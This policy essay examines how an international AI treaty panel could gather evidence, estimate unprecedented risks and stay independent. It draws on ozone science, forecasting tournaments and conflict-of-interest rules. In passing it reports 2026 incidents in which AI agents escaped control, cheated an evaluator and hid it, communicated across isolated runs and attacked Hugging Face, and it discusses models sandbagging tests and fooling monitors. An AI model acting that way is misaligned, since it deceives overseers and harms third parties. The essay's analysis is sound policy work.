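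Public databases of AI incidents have a similar gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to compile entries from news articles, so it can miss a serious failure that no journalist heard about. It can also list events in which no AI system did anything, such as the company reorganisation in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). A panel could use the monitor to find cases worth investigating, but not to count them.

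Whistleblowers can reveal what a developer hides, and the developer can't withdraw information once an employee has passed it on. But it can dismiss the employee, and legal protection may not cover disclosures to a panel. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as enacted, protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to responsible people inside the developer, a list that doesn't include international panels. A whistleblower usually has only part of the information and may have a grievance, so the panel would need access to the developer's records to check the account.

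### Evidence a panel cannot publish

Much of what a panel learned from these sources would have to stay confidential, because publishing it would expose trade secrets, help attackers or identify an informant. Medicines regulators handle this problem routinely. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States gives the Food and Drug Administration its trial data and manufacturing methods, and the agency publishes its reasoning with the trade secrets removed. Companies cooperate because they cannot sell the drug otherwise. The AI evaluators have no comparable way to secure cooperation, but a treaty could provide one by treating a refusal to share evidence as a reason to withhold permission for a training run.

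The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets during inspections. An inspected country can cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go, but must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. The convention also has a commission to consider breaches of confidentiality that involve both a member state and the organisation that conducts the inspections. Companies cannot take a complaint directly to the commission, and an AI treaty might need to give them that right to secure their cooperation.

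An AI panel could publish its conclusion and say whether the evidence it had to leave out was important, as Wijk and colleagues did at the top of their report. It could also list what it had asked to see and what the developer refused, which Transluce has promised to do. Both steps would help readers judge how much to trust the conclusion, but governments would still have to accept it without being able to check it. The United States asked for that kind of trust when it accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit on nuclear tests, and its estimates were wrong.

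Letting experts from a rival country see the same evidence would be more convincing, but the United States is unlikely to let Chinese experts read how OpenAI trains its models, and China would be no more willing to open its companies to Americans. Nuclear inspectors have faced a harder version of this problem. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that could measure a classified weapon component and show the inspector only a green or red light, depending on whether the component had the agreed properties. They never used the system, but they showed that inspectors could in principle verify a component without seeing it.

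The equivalent for AI would be a test that several governments had agreed on in advance. The developer would run it on its own premises in front of their observers, and only the scores would leave the building. China could learn whether an American model had a certain ability without learning how OpenAI had built it. The observers would have to be sure that the developer was running the right model, and they would get answers only to questions they had thought of beforehand. No such test would have uncovered the message board at OpenAI, because the investigators learned how it worked by reading transcripts.

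## Judging risks that have no observational record

Even a panel with every log from every developer would know only what AI systems had already done. Supporters of a treaty worry most about people permanently losing control of AI, which hasn't happened. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers control lost when people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. OpenAI's agents escaped their developer's control in the summer of 2026, but people stopped them, and the agents were far from surpassing humans at everything.

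Sceptics object that AI does not suit a treaty panel. They argue that governments trust the ozone, test-ban and climate bodies because those bodies summarise measurements that a rival can repeat. Nobody has measured a loss of control over superhuman AI, so a panel would have nothing to summarise, and any probability it gave would be an opinion presented as science. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, replied that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. She is right that nobody calculated Hubinger's figure from past cases, but the ozone scientists also had no past cases when they first warned governments.

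### Ozone before anyone had measured a loss

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks these gases down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom away from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and ends up unchanged, so it can repeat this tens of thousands of times. Nobody had measured any ozone loss from CFCs when Molina and Rowland published, but the United States still banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

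Estimates of the eventual loss then changed repeatedly as chemists remeasured the reactions. Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences put it at about 7 per cent in 1976, 16 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984, so a government that read only the latest report would have had reason to worry less.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of polar ice clouds that turn fairly harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists were still debating whether chlorine or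 unusual winds had caused the Antarctic loss, and the Ozone Trends Panel did not report on the northern middle latitudes until six months later.

Governments have acted on scientific advice about a harm before anyone had firmly measured it and traced its cause, which defeats the simplest form of the objection. But by 1987 scientists had measured nearly everything else. They knew how much CFC was in the air and how fast chlorine destroyed ozone in a laboratory, and they had used balloons to detect the by-product of that reaction in the stratosphere.

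The theory of how people might lose control of AI also has several steps. Training gives a system a goal its developers didn't intend, the system is able to pursue that goal, its surroundings let it, and people cannot stop it. Researchers have seen the first three steps on a small scale, but they have no way to test the last one safely. Extrapolating from small-scale results is harder than it was for ozone. A chlorine atom reacts in the stratosphere much as it does in a flask at the same temperature and pressure, whereas a more capable model may behave quite differently from its predecessor.

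The lack of a record is therefore a weaker objection than it appears. A stronger one is that scientists understand AI systems less well than chemists understood chlorine. The ozone models are also a warning to both sides of the argument about AI, because they were right that CFCs destroy ozone but badly wrong about where and how fast. The last estimates before the ozone hole was discovered were the most reassuring.

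### What a clean record proves

People often answer worries about AI by pointing out that no model has escaped human control for good. Statisticians have a quick way to work out how much a clean record is worth. If each trial has a probability p of failing, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives:

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

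Suppose developers have trained 60 frontier models without losing control of any. The rule of three gives 3/60, so the record is compatible with a risk of up to 5 per cent for each new model. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 models with no loss of control.

The true risk could be higher than even 5 per cent, because the rule assumes that the trials are equally risky and independent. Developers build each new model to be more capable than the last, so safe trials of earlier models are poor evidence that the next one will be safe. Developers also train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in the method might stay hidden until models become capable enough, and then appear in all of them.

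Testing one model thousands of times helps only a little. The tests measure how that model behaves in tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The runs may also not be independent. During the 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents communicated across runs that were meant to be isolated, so it would have been wrong to count each run as an independent trial.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

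If a developer cannot prove safety from its record, it can offer an argument instead, for example that a model lacks some ability it would need to escape. A panel reviewing that argument has to allow for the chance that it contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report estimates the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. For that reader, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

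For AI, suppose a developer argues that a new model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping control in its first year. The panel's reviewers think the argument looks good but give it a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, and they put the chance of escape in that case at 1 per cent:

- If the argument is sound: 0.00001 × 0.95 = 0.0000095
- If the argument is flawed: 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

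The total is about 0.00051, or roughly 1 in 2,000, and 98 per cent of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the developer did more work and lowered its own figure to one in a billion, the total would hardly change, so the panel would do better to look for flaws in the argument.

A one in a thousand chance that an argument is flawed is in line with a study cited by Ord and colleagues, which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected the contribution of one form of lithium and predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

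Like people judging AI safety, physicists have had to assess a risk with no observational record. Critics feared that particle colliders might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, put the risk below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying stars or planets. Five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only look back on a planet that survived, however rare such planets are. After correcting for this, they arrived at an even lower estimate, below one in a trillion per year.

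That outcome points to the formula's weakness. Nobody knows what number to use for P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, as Ord and colleagues admit. A worried reviewer can choose 10 per cent and a relaxed one 0.001 per cent. But to use the formula, they must at least state the number they disagree about. The formula also tempers absurdly confident claims, such as the probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ that one physicist mentioned in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Predictions of near-certain doom need the same correction in the other direction. A small chance of error barely changes an estimate such as Hubinger's 10 per cent.

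A second argument helps if it would hold even when the first fails. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory, gave three such arguments that the Large Hadron Collider would not produce a dangerous black hole. If the AI developer in the example added an independent argument of equal quality, the chance that both were flawed would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, and the risk would fall from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 29,000. But independent arguments are hard to find for AI. A developer might argue that its model did badly on tests of dangerous abilities and that monitors would catch any misbehaviour. A model that can hide its abilities from testers may also be able to fool the monitors, in which case both arguments fail.

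### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The reviewers' 5 per cent and 1 per cent are judgments, and experts differ in how well they make them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method of expert elicitation that measures this. He asks each expert calibration questions to which he knows the answers and they don't. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that the expert sees a 5 per cent chance that the truth is below the low figure and a 5 per cent chance that it is above the high one.

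On 20 questions, the truth should fall below a well-calibrated expert's low figure about once and above the high figure about once. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert whose ranges miss the truth twice at each end, with the other 16 answers split evenly around the middle figure, scores about 0.62. One whose ranges are so narrow that they miss five times at each end scores about 0.0001. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so nobody can do well by giving enormous ranges. The result is the expert's weight on the questions that nobody can answer yet, and experts with very low calibration scores can get no weight.

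In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used the method to ask 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2100. For 2°C of warming, their combined median estimate was 26 centimetres, with a 5 per cent chance of more than 81. For 5°C, the figures were 51 and 178 centimetres. The high figures matter most to anybody building a sea wall, but computer models are least reliable for them because they represent the collapse of ice cliffs and shelves poorly. The IPCC used the results in its next assessment but assigned them low confidence.

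The ice sheet estimates are a fair precedent for eliciting estimates about AI, because no living person has seen an ice sheet collapse. But the ice specialists had decades of satellite measurements, as well as geological traces of higher seas in earlier warm periods. Their calibration questions also came from their own field, so a good score was probably some evidence of good judgment about ice. An AI panel could ask its experts about events due within a year, such as the next test results, but a good score on those questions might not be evidence of good judgment about catastrophe.

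The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has since tested that. In 2022 it brought together 169 people, including experts on AI, nuclear war, climate or pandemics, and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political and economic events over short periods. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk a person expected. A panel that weighted these forecasters by accuracy would therefore have learned very little about whose estimates of long-term risk to trust.

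The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. On average, they had given a 25 per cent chance to the progress that occurred on four measures, while the superforecasters had given 10 per cent. For example, the experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent. But both groups' estimates were far too low, and the four results mostly reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one test of judgment than to four.

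### What forecasters expect from AI

Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave 6 per cent and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent.

Surveys of AI researchers produce similar numbers, but the numbers depend on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. When they asked about AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5 per cent. When they asked other respondents about the same outcome resulting from humans failing to control AI, the median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. A panel should not read much into the difference between 5 and 10 per cent in any survey.

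The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely it was that there would be a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The experts put the probability at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows that their answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

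| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts are unsure of the level of risk, but if AI progress is rapid, their median estimates are about twelve times as high by 2030 and five times as high by 2050 and 2100. This may be the most useful result in the literature for a treaty, because most draft treaties would limit the speed of AI progress.

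Experts and superforecasters also agree that smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster a 70 per cent chance, that by 2050 AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage in a single event. A panel could eventually use a record of such events to learn about larger ones, much as seismologists learn about large earthquakes from small ones, but it would first need reason to think that small and large AI accidents have similar causes.

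These forecasts are already out of date. The institute asked for them before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In its previous survey, held in April and May, the institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a model reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

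The forecasts are also quick judgments. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute now also publishes risk forecasts by a group of AI models, which can update their answers constantly. But AI models have no more past catastrophes to learn from than people do, and governments may reasonably hesitate to use a developer's own model to judge how dangerous such models are.

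### Why the gap persists

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, tested whether people who disagree about AI risk would converge if they spent longer discussing it. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

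Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both groups also expected powerful AI, and thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans in almost all economically important fields by 2100.

The sceptics and the concerned participants started from different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics thought it usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI. They also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants had in mind the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents, and they expected events to move much faster. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were close.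 The concerned participants gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, to a broader set of terrible outcomes that included a collapse in human well-being.

The choice of participants made the gap look wider than it is among experts generally. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, helped to find the concerned group. The institute's larger 2026 panel gave AI a much lower chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 than the concerned group gave it of ending civilisation by 2100. The panel was considering a shorter period, but also a much less severe outcome. The choice of experts seems to affect the estimates about as much as the choice between experts and superforecasters.

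By spring 2026, experts and superforecasters had come to have almost identical expectations of how important AI would be by 2040, mostly because the superforecasters had raised theirs. The institute's summary of its catastrophe forecasts gives medians only for the experts, so it doesn't show whether the two groups have moved closer on those as well.

A UN panel would probably find the same assumptions among its members. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus, so it could publish the full range of its members' estimates, with the reasons on each side. Averaging 20 and 0.12 per cent would give about 10 per cent, which neither group believed.

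### The brief on the OpenAI incident

In its September 2026 brief on the attack on Hugging Face, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had to decide how much one incident could show about a risk that nobody has observed. The summary on its web page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, clearly separates what happened from what might happen later.

The panel lists what the agents did between May and July, including cheating an evaluator and trying to hide it, and notes that no human directed the individual steps. These facts come from both companies' disclosures and METR's investigation. The panel then examines how the same mechanisms could cause more serious harm as agents become more capable. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but says that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to stop more capable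 ones.

That last point is sound, for the same reason that a clean record is weak evidence about the next model. Refusing to give a number is harder to defend. The panel was right that "no reliable estimate" of human marginalisation or extinction exists, but it could have reported the unreliable estimates and their weaknesses, as the IPCC did for ice sheets. The panel had also warned of catastrophe in its preliminary report without saying how likely it was.

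The press release for the brief was worded less carefully than the summary. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but one incident is weak evidence of a trend. The release also says the default interpretation is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the panel should have stopped at that interpretation. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because the company gave agents a fixed goal and weak limits, which led to harmful shortcuts. They would rather hold companies liable than base policy on a disputed story about catastrophe. They also object to how the panel describes the agents. The panel says words like "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but elsewhere it writes that agents "willingly took the risk"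 of losing a reward for the benefit of their group.

They are right about the language, because a log records what an agent wrote and did, and "willingly" is an interpretation of that record. The panel separated observation from projection but sometimes presented interpretation as observation. A treaty body that did so in a disputed case would quickly lose the trust of whichever government the finding hurt.

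Their main argument is less convincing. If agents reliably take harmful shortcuts whenever their limits are weak, more capable agents with weak limits will be more dangerous, whoever is to blame. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a court can't collect more than a company has. The panel itself notes that some losses may be too large for a single firm to cover.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

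The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures they take before the evidence is clear may prove unnecessary or useless, but the harm may come while they wait.

Ord and colleagues treat a risk as at least as bad as the number of people it could kill multiplied by its probability. If an existential catastrophe would kill nearly all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, even the sceptics' 0.12 per cent chance of one is equivalent, on this rough calculation, to about 10 million deaths, and the concerned group's 20 per cent to about 1.6 billion.

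Restrictions can also do harm. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and a treaty delayed it by ten years. The delay would lead to 10 million deaths. On the sceptics' figures, the treaty would save only as many lives as the delay lost, and only if it removed all of the risk. On the concerned group's figures, it would be worth having even if it removed a hundredth of the risk. So the two sides have good reason to disagree about a ten-year halt, but not about measures that cause little delay, such as incident reports and outside testing, which make sense on either estimate. Several of the sceptics seem to have seen it this way, and one remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured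 slowing or stopping frontier development. The same reasoning may explain why they did so even though most researchers' estimates of catastrophe are far below 50 per cent.

Multiplying by billions of deaths could justify banning almost anything unless a panel also requires a plausible mechanism. Ord and colleagues considered this problem using the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster. A panel can apply the same test by asking how much of a proposed mechanism researchers have observed. CFCs passed this test in 1974, when chemists had measured parts of the reaction but had not detected any loss of ozone. The case that loss of control over AI passes has been stronger since the summer of 2026.

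Governments that wait for the two sides to agree will probably still be waiting in 2030, because new evidence is unlikely to settle the argument by then. The participants in the 2023 study looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer, whichever way it went, to reduce the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

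One danger of acting early is that a restriction can outlast the reasons for it, as the whaling ban arguably has. The Montreal Protocol's parties avoided much of this danger by starting with modest limits and scheduling reviews. Governments regulating AI could do something similar and ask a panel to say in advance which observations would raise or lower its estimate of the risk. The sceptics in the 2023 study said they would respond to demonstrations of harmful power-seeking, while the concerned participants cared more about progress in making AI systems follow human intentions. Neither kind of evidence would persuade everyone, but a panel that had published both as criteria beforehand would find it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

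Some governments are no longer waiting to act. On 12 June 2026 the United States suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Two days earlier, forecasters had finished estimating when a major government would first restrict a release on safety grounds, and their median was 2030. The suspension didn't count under the survey's rules because the models had already been released. Three weeks after the suspension, UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the UN panel's preliminary report and told governments "do not wait", according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026).

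## Keeping a panel independent of developers and governments

Nobody can check an estimate of an unprecedented harm against measurements, so governments will judge it partly by who made it and who paid them. AI developers would gain from a panel that was lenient, or harder on their competitors, and governments want findings that help them in negotiations. Both can influence a panel through its members, funding, agenda, staff or the wording of its findings, and a government can also threaten to leave.

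The UN AI Panel has already faced complaints about most of these. A week after its preliminary report came out in July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown how it keeps its distance from companies or states. They objected that outsiders had to take its independence on trust, but they did not accuse it of capture.

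### Choosing the members

In February 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could get Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist, replaced as chair of the IPCC. A year later the US government backed an Indian engineer, Rajendra Pachauri, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49. Many developing countries wanted a chair from a developing country, so the lobbying may not have decided the vote. Replacing Watson did not soften the IPCC's findings. The last assessment under Watson had found it "likely" that people caused most of the recent warming, and the first under Pachauri, in 2007, raised that to "very likely". Hundreds of authors write an IPCC assessment, and the chair has limited control over what they find. The UN AI Panel has only 40 members, so each appointment matters more.

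The General Assembly approved all 40 members as a single list in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. Ukraine abstained because of one Russian nominee who, it said, had close links to Russian institutions and was managing a leading state-owned bank. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes his job more narrowly, as managing director for "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, but adds that he chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

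A vote on the whole list makes it hard for a government to exclude a scientist it dislikes, which is good protection against what happened to Watson. But it also meant that nobody ruled on the merits of Ukraine's objection. An AI treaty could keep the single list and have a committee examine specific complaints about candidates before the vote.

The limit of two members per nationality is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* raised the concern that it would shut out world-class experts. With about 65 applicants per seat, the loss of expertise was probably small. The bigger problem is that the limit doesn't take employers into account. The UN lists only two members as American, but at least 11 of the 40 work for an American-owned company or an American university. A Chinese official looking for a reason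 to distrust the panel could cite those ties, even though the US government opposed the panel.

### Members' employers

The panel also allows at most two members per affiliation, but this doesn't limit industry's overall share, since 20 companies with two employees each could fill every seat. Four members hold their main jobs at large American technology firms, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out. The firms are Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Other members have founded smaller companies, and one, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud business before moving to a research laboratory. If a former executive still owned shares in his old company, that would be a current interest, and a published declaration would show whether he did.

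Governments went furthest in excluding industry under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. Article 5.3, restated in WHO FCTC (2014), obliges the parties to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under the guidelines, governments should not send anyone to treaty meetings who is employed by the industry or by a body working to further its interests. According to the campaign group Corporate Accountability (2021), each party has also agreed to confirm formally that it has been mindful of this rule when naming its representatives. The parties had good reason to be strict, because an inquiry in 2000 had found that tobacco companies secretly paid some of the WHO's consultants.

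In October 2025 the treaty's secretariat warned that tobacco companies were trying to place sympathetic people in national delegations and were working through front groups, according to HIFA's *Tobacco industry targets WHO FCTC COP and MOP negotiations* (2025). The rule probably still has some effect, since a company that could send its own staff would have less use for a front group. But the rule covers the delegates who negotiate, and few people would argue that they need a cigarette maker's help to understand smoking. It is less clear that experts can assess frontier AI without help from its developers.

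The European Union nevertheless bars anyone employed by, or under contract to, a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models from joining the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act. Candidates must also declare relevant interests, including those of close relatives. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish civil liberties group ICCL argued for strict rules, warning that AI companies would get decisions overturned in court if the panel was not impartial, as a drug company had recently done. In that case, from March 2024, the EU's highest court annulled the refusal of a treatment for alcohol dependence, in part because an expert consulted by the European Medicines Agency was also working on a rival product. The company had to show only a legitimate doubt about the expert's impartiality, not actual bias.

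That ruling would matter a great deal to a treaty panel that advised on individual training runs, because one company would gain or lose directly from the advice. It would matter less to a panel that only assessed evidence, because no applicant would be there to sue it.

### Public or confidential declarations

The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database. The WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, while the IPCC keeps such declarations confidential.

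Under the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), candidates fill in a form about their jobs, investments, patents, research funding and unpaid positions. The elected officers of the working group review authors' forms before any work starts and can refer hard cases to a central committee. Authors with a conflict normally have to leave unless they can resolve it by selling the relevant shares or staying out of certain decisions. The committee can make an exception for somebody whose contribution is unique, but must then publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception. The IPCC destroys the forms five years after the assessment cycle ends.

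In May 2011 the IPCC announced that renewable sources could supply close to 80 per cent of the world's energy by 2050. The figure came from a scenario by a Greenpeace employee who was also a lead author of the IPCC report behind the announcement. Under the conflict-of-interest procedures the IPCC approved that November, he would have had to declare the job. But the people reviewing his declaration could still have let him stay, and readers would have learned of the decision only if the committee had treated it as an exception.

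Confidentiality may encourage candid answers, but it prevents outsiders from telling whether the reviewers are strict. Public disclosure forms let journalists and rivals find what the reviewers missed. But an experiment published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore suggests that disclosure is not enough. Volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with advice from people who had seen it more closely. Advisers who were paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid for high guesses suggested about $20, and when they also had to disclose how they were paid, they suggested about $24. The volunteers allowed for the bias, but not by enough. The effect is probably smaller on a panel, where experts can contradict one another, but the result is a good reason to combine disclosure with recusal, as the ozone technology panel does.

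A draft resolution from the United Nations (2025) "encourages" candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, while the final resolution requires them to. The final resolution does not specify who reviews the disclosures, what happens to a member with a conflict, or whether the public may see them. Tucker and colleagues found no members' declarations in the preliminary report. They want the panel to publish one for each member and to set up a standing committee with rules on recusal.

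In its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relies on a different protection. Its members have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. UN regulations also cover their conduct. The promise is useful, especially for a member whose government might pressure them. But a Meta researcher who owns Meta shares has a financial reason to avoid findings that would hurt the company, even if no one instructs them to.

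### What exclusion would cost

The argument for including company employees is that companies train nearly all the leading models, so a panel without their staff would lack people who know how such models behave before release. The UN panel gets less of this knowledge than its membership suggests. None of its members works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Of its members from Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, only Meta's mainly studies frontier AI, going by the UN's short biographies. The Microsoft member runs a laboratory in Kenya that applies AI to social problems, and the Google DeepMind member leads research with a focus on healthcare. Employees who know a company's secrets have also usually signed contracts not to share them. The panel therefore has the appearance of a conflict of interest but gets little inside information.

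Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a compromise in the Oxford design for the panel, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. An expert committee with no direct ties to industry or government would draft the annual report, and a separate council would bring in companies' views. Each working group could also include up to three people with industry ties, who would have no vote on the final text. In a group of 15, three people would hold a fifth of the seats, twice industry's share of the UN panel.

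Hearings might work even better for a treaty. A panel could question a developer's engineers about a particular training run, then have them leave before it discussed its conclusions. The engineers would be legally required to answer, which they are not when AI evaluators question them now. The panel would still need members who could recognize an evasive answer. Former employees could do this if they had sold their shares. So could some academics, although companies fund a lot of academic AI research.

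### Money

In its report, the panel thanks three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund for the money and in-kind support that made its work possible. Tucker and colleagues object that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from in-kind support. The UN General Assembly had asked for voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency", and naming the four contributors only minimally meets that request.

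In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such a tie is more remote than a salary. A donor who once invested in an AI company may have since sold that investment, or may want the panel to succeed for reasons unrelated to its investments. Readers can judge this only if they know how much each donor gave, when, and on what terms.

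Independent funding is scarce in this field. Tech Policy Press published the critique by Tucker and colleagues with a note disclosing that the publication, too, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Dignum disclosed that she had sat on the UN body that first recommended the panel. These brief disclosures contain more information about the critics' interests than the panel's report contains about its own members' interests.

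Tucker and colleagues propose pooling donations so that nobody can link one government's money to one report. This would stop a donor from paying for a report it wanted, but not from withholding next year's contribution. The IPCC pools its donations in a trust fund and still ran short of money after the United States stopped supporting it. Compulsory dues are more reliable because a UN member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly. At the meeting that appointed the AI panel, the Assembly noted that three countries had paid enough to avoid this penalty. The penalty puts less pressure on a large debtor, which can pay just enough to keep its vote, as the United States did in the 1990s.

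Developers could also pay. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from application fees, which drug companies owe whatever the agency decides. A treaty could similarly charge developers for each application to train a large model. The panel should not keep the fees, because that would give it a reason to want more applications.

### The agenda

A panel can answer every question honestly and still mislead people by its choice of questions. Tucker and colleagues ask why the preliminary report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk but covers the harms of systems already in use in much less depth. They note that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, nobody can tell whether it weighed their importance or wrote about what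 it knew best.

Salvaggio (2026) goes further in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, seeing Yoshua Bengio's concern with existential risk in the report's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as working towards "human-defined objectives". The panel instead describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or designers. Salvaggio thinks this wording draws attention to what a system can do and away from the people who decided to build it that way.

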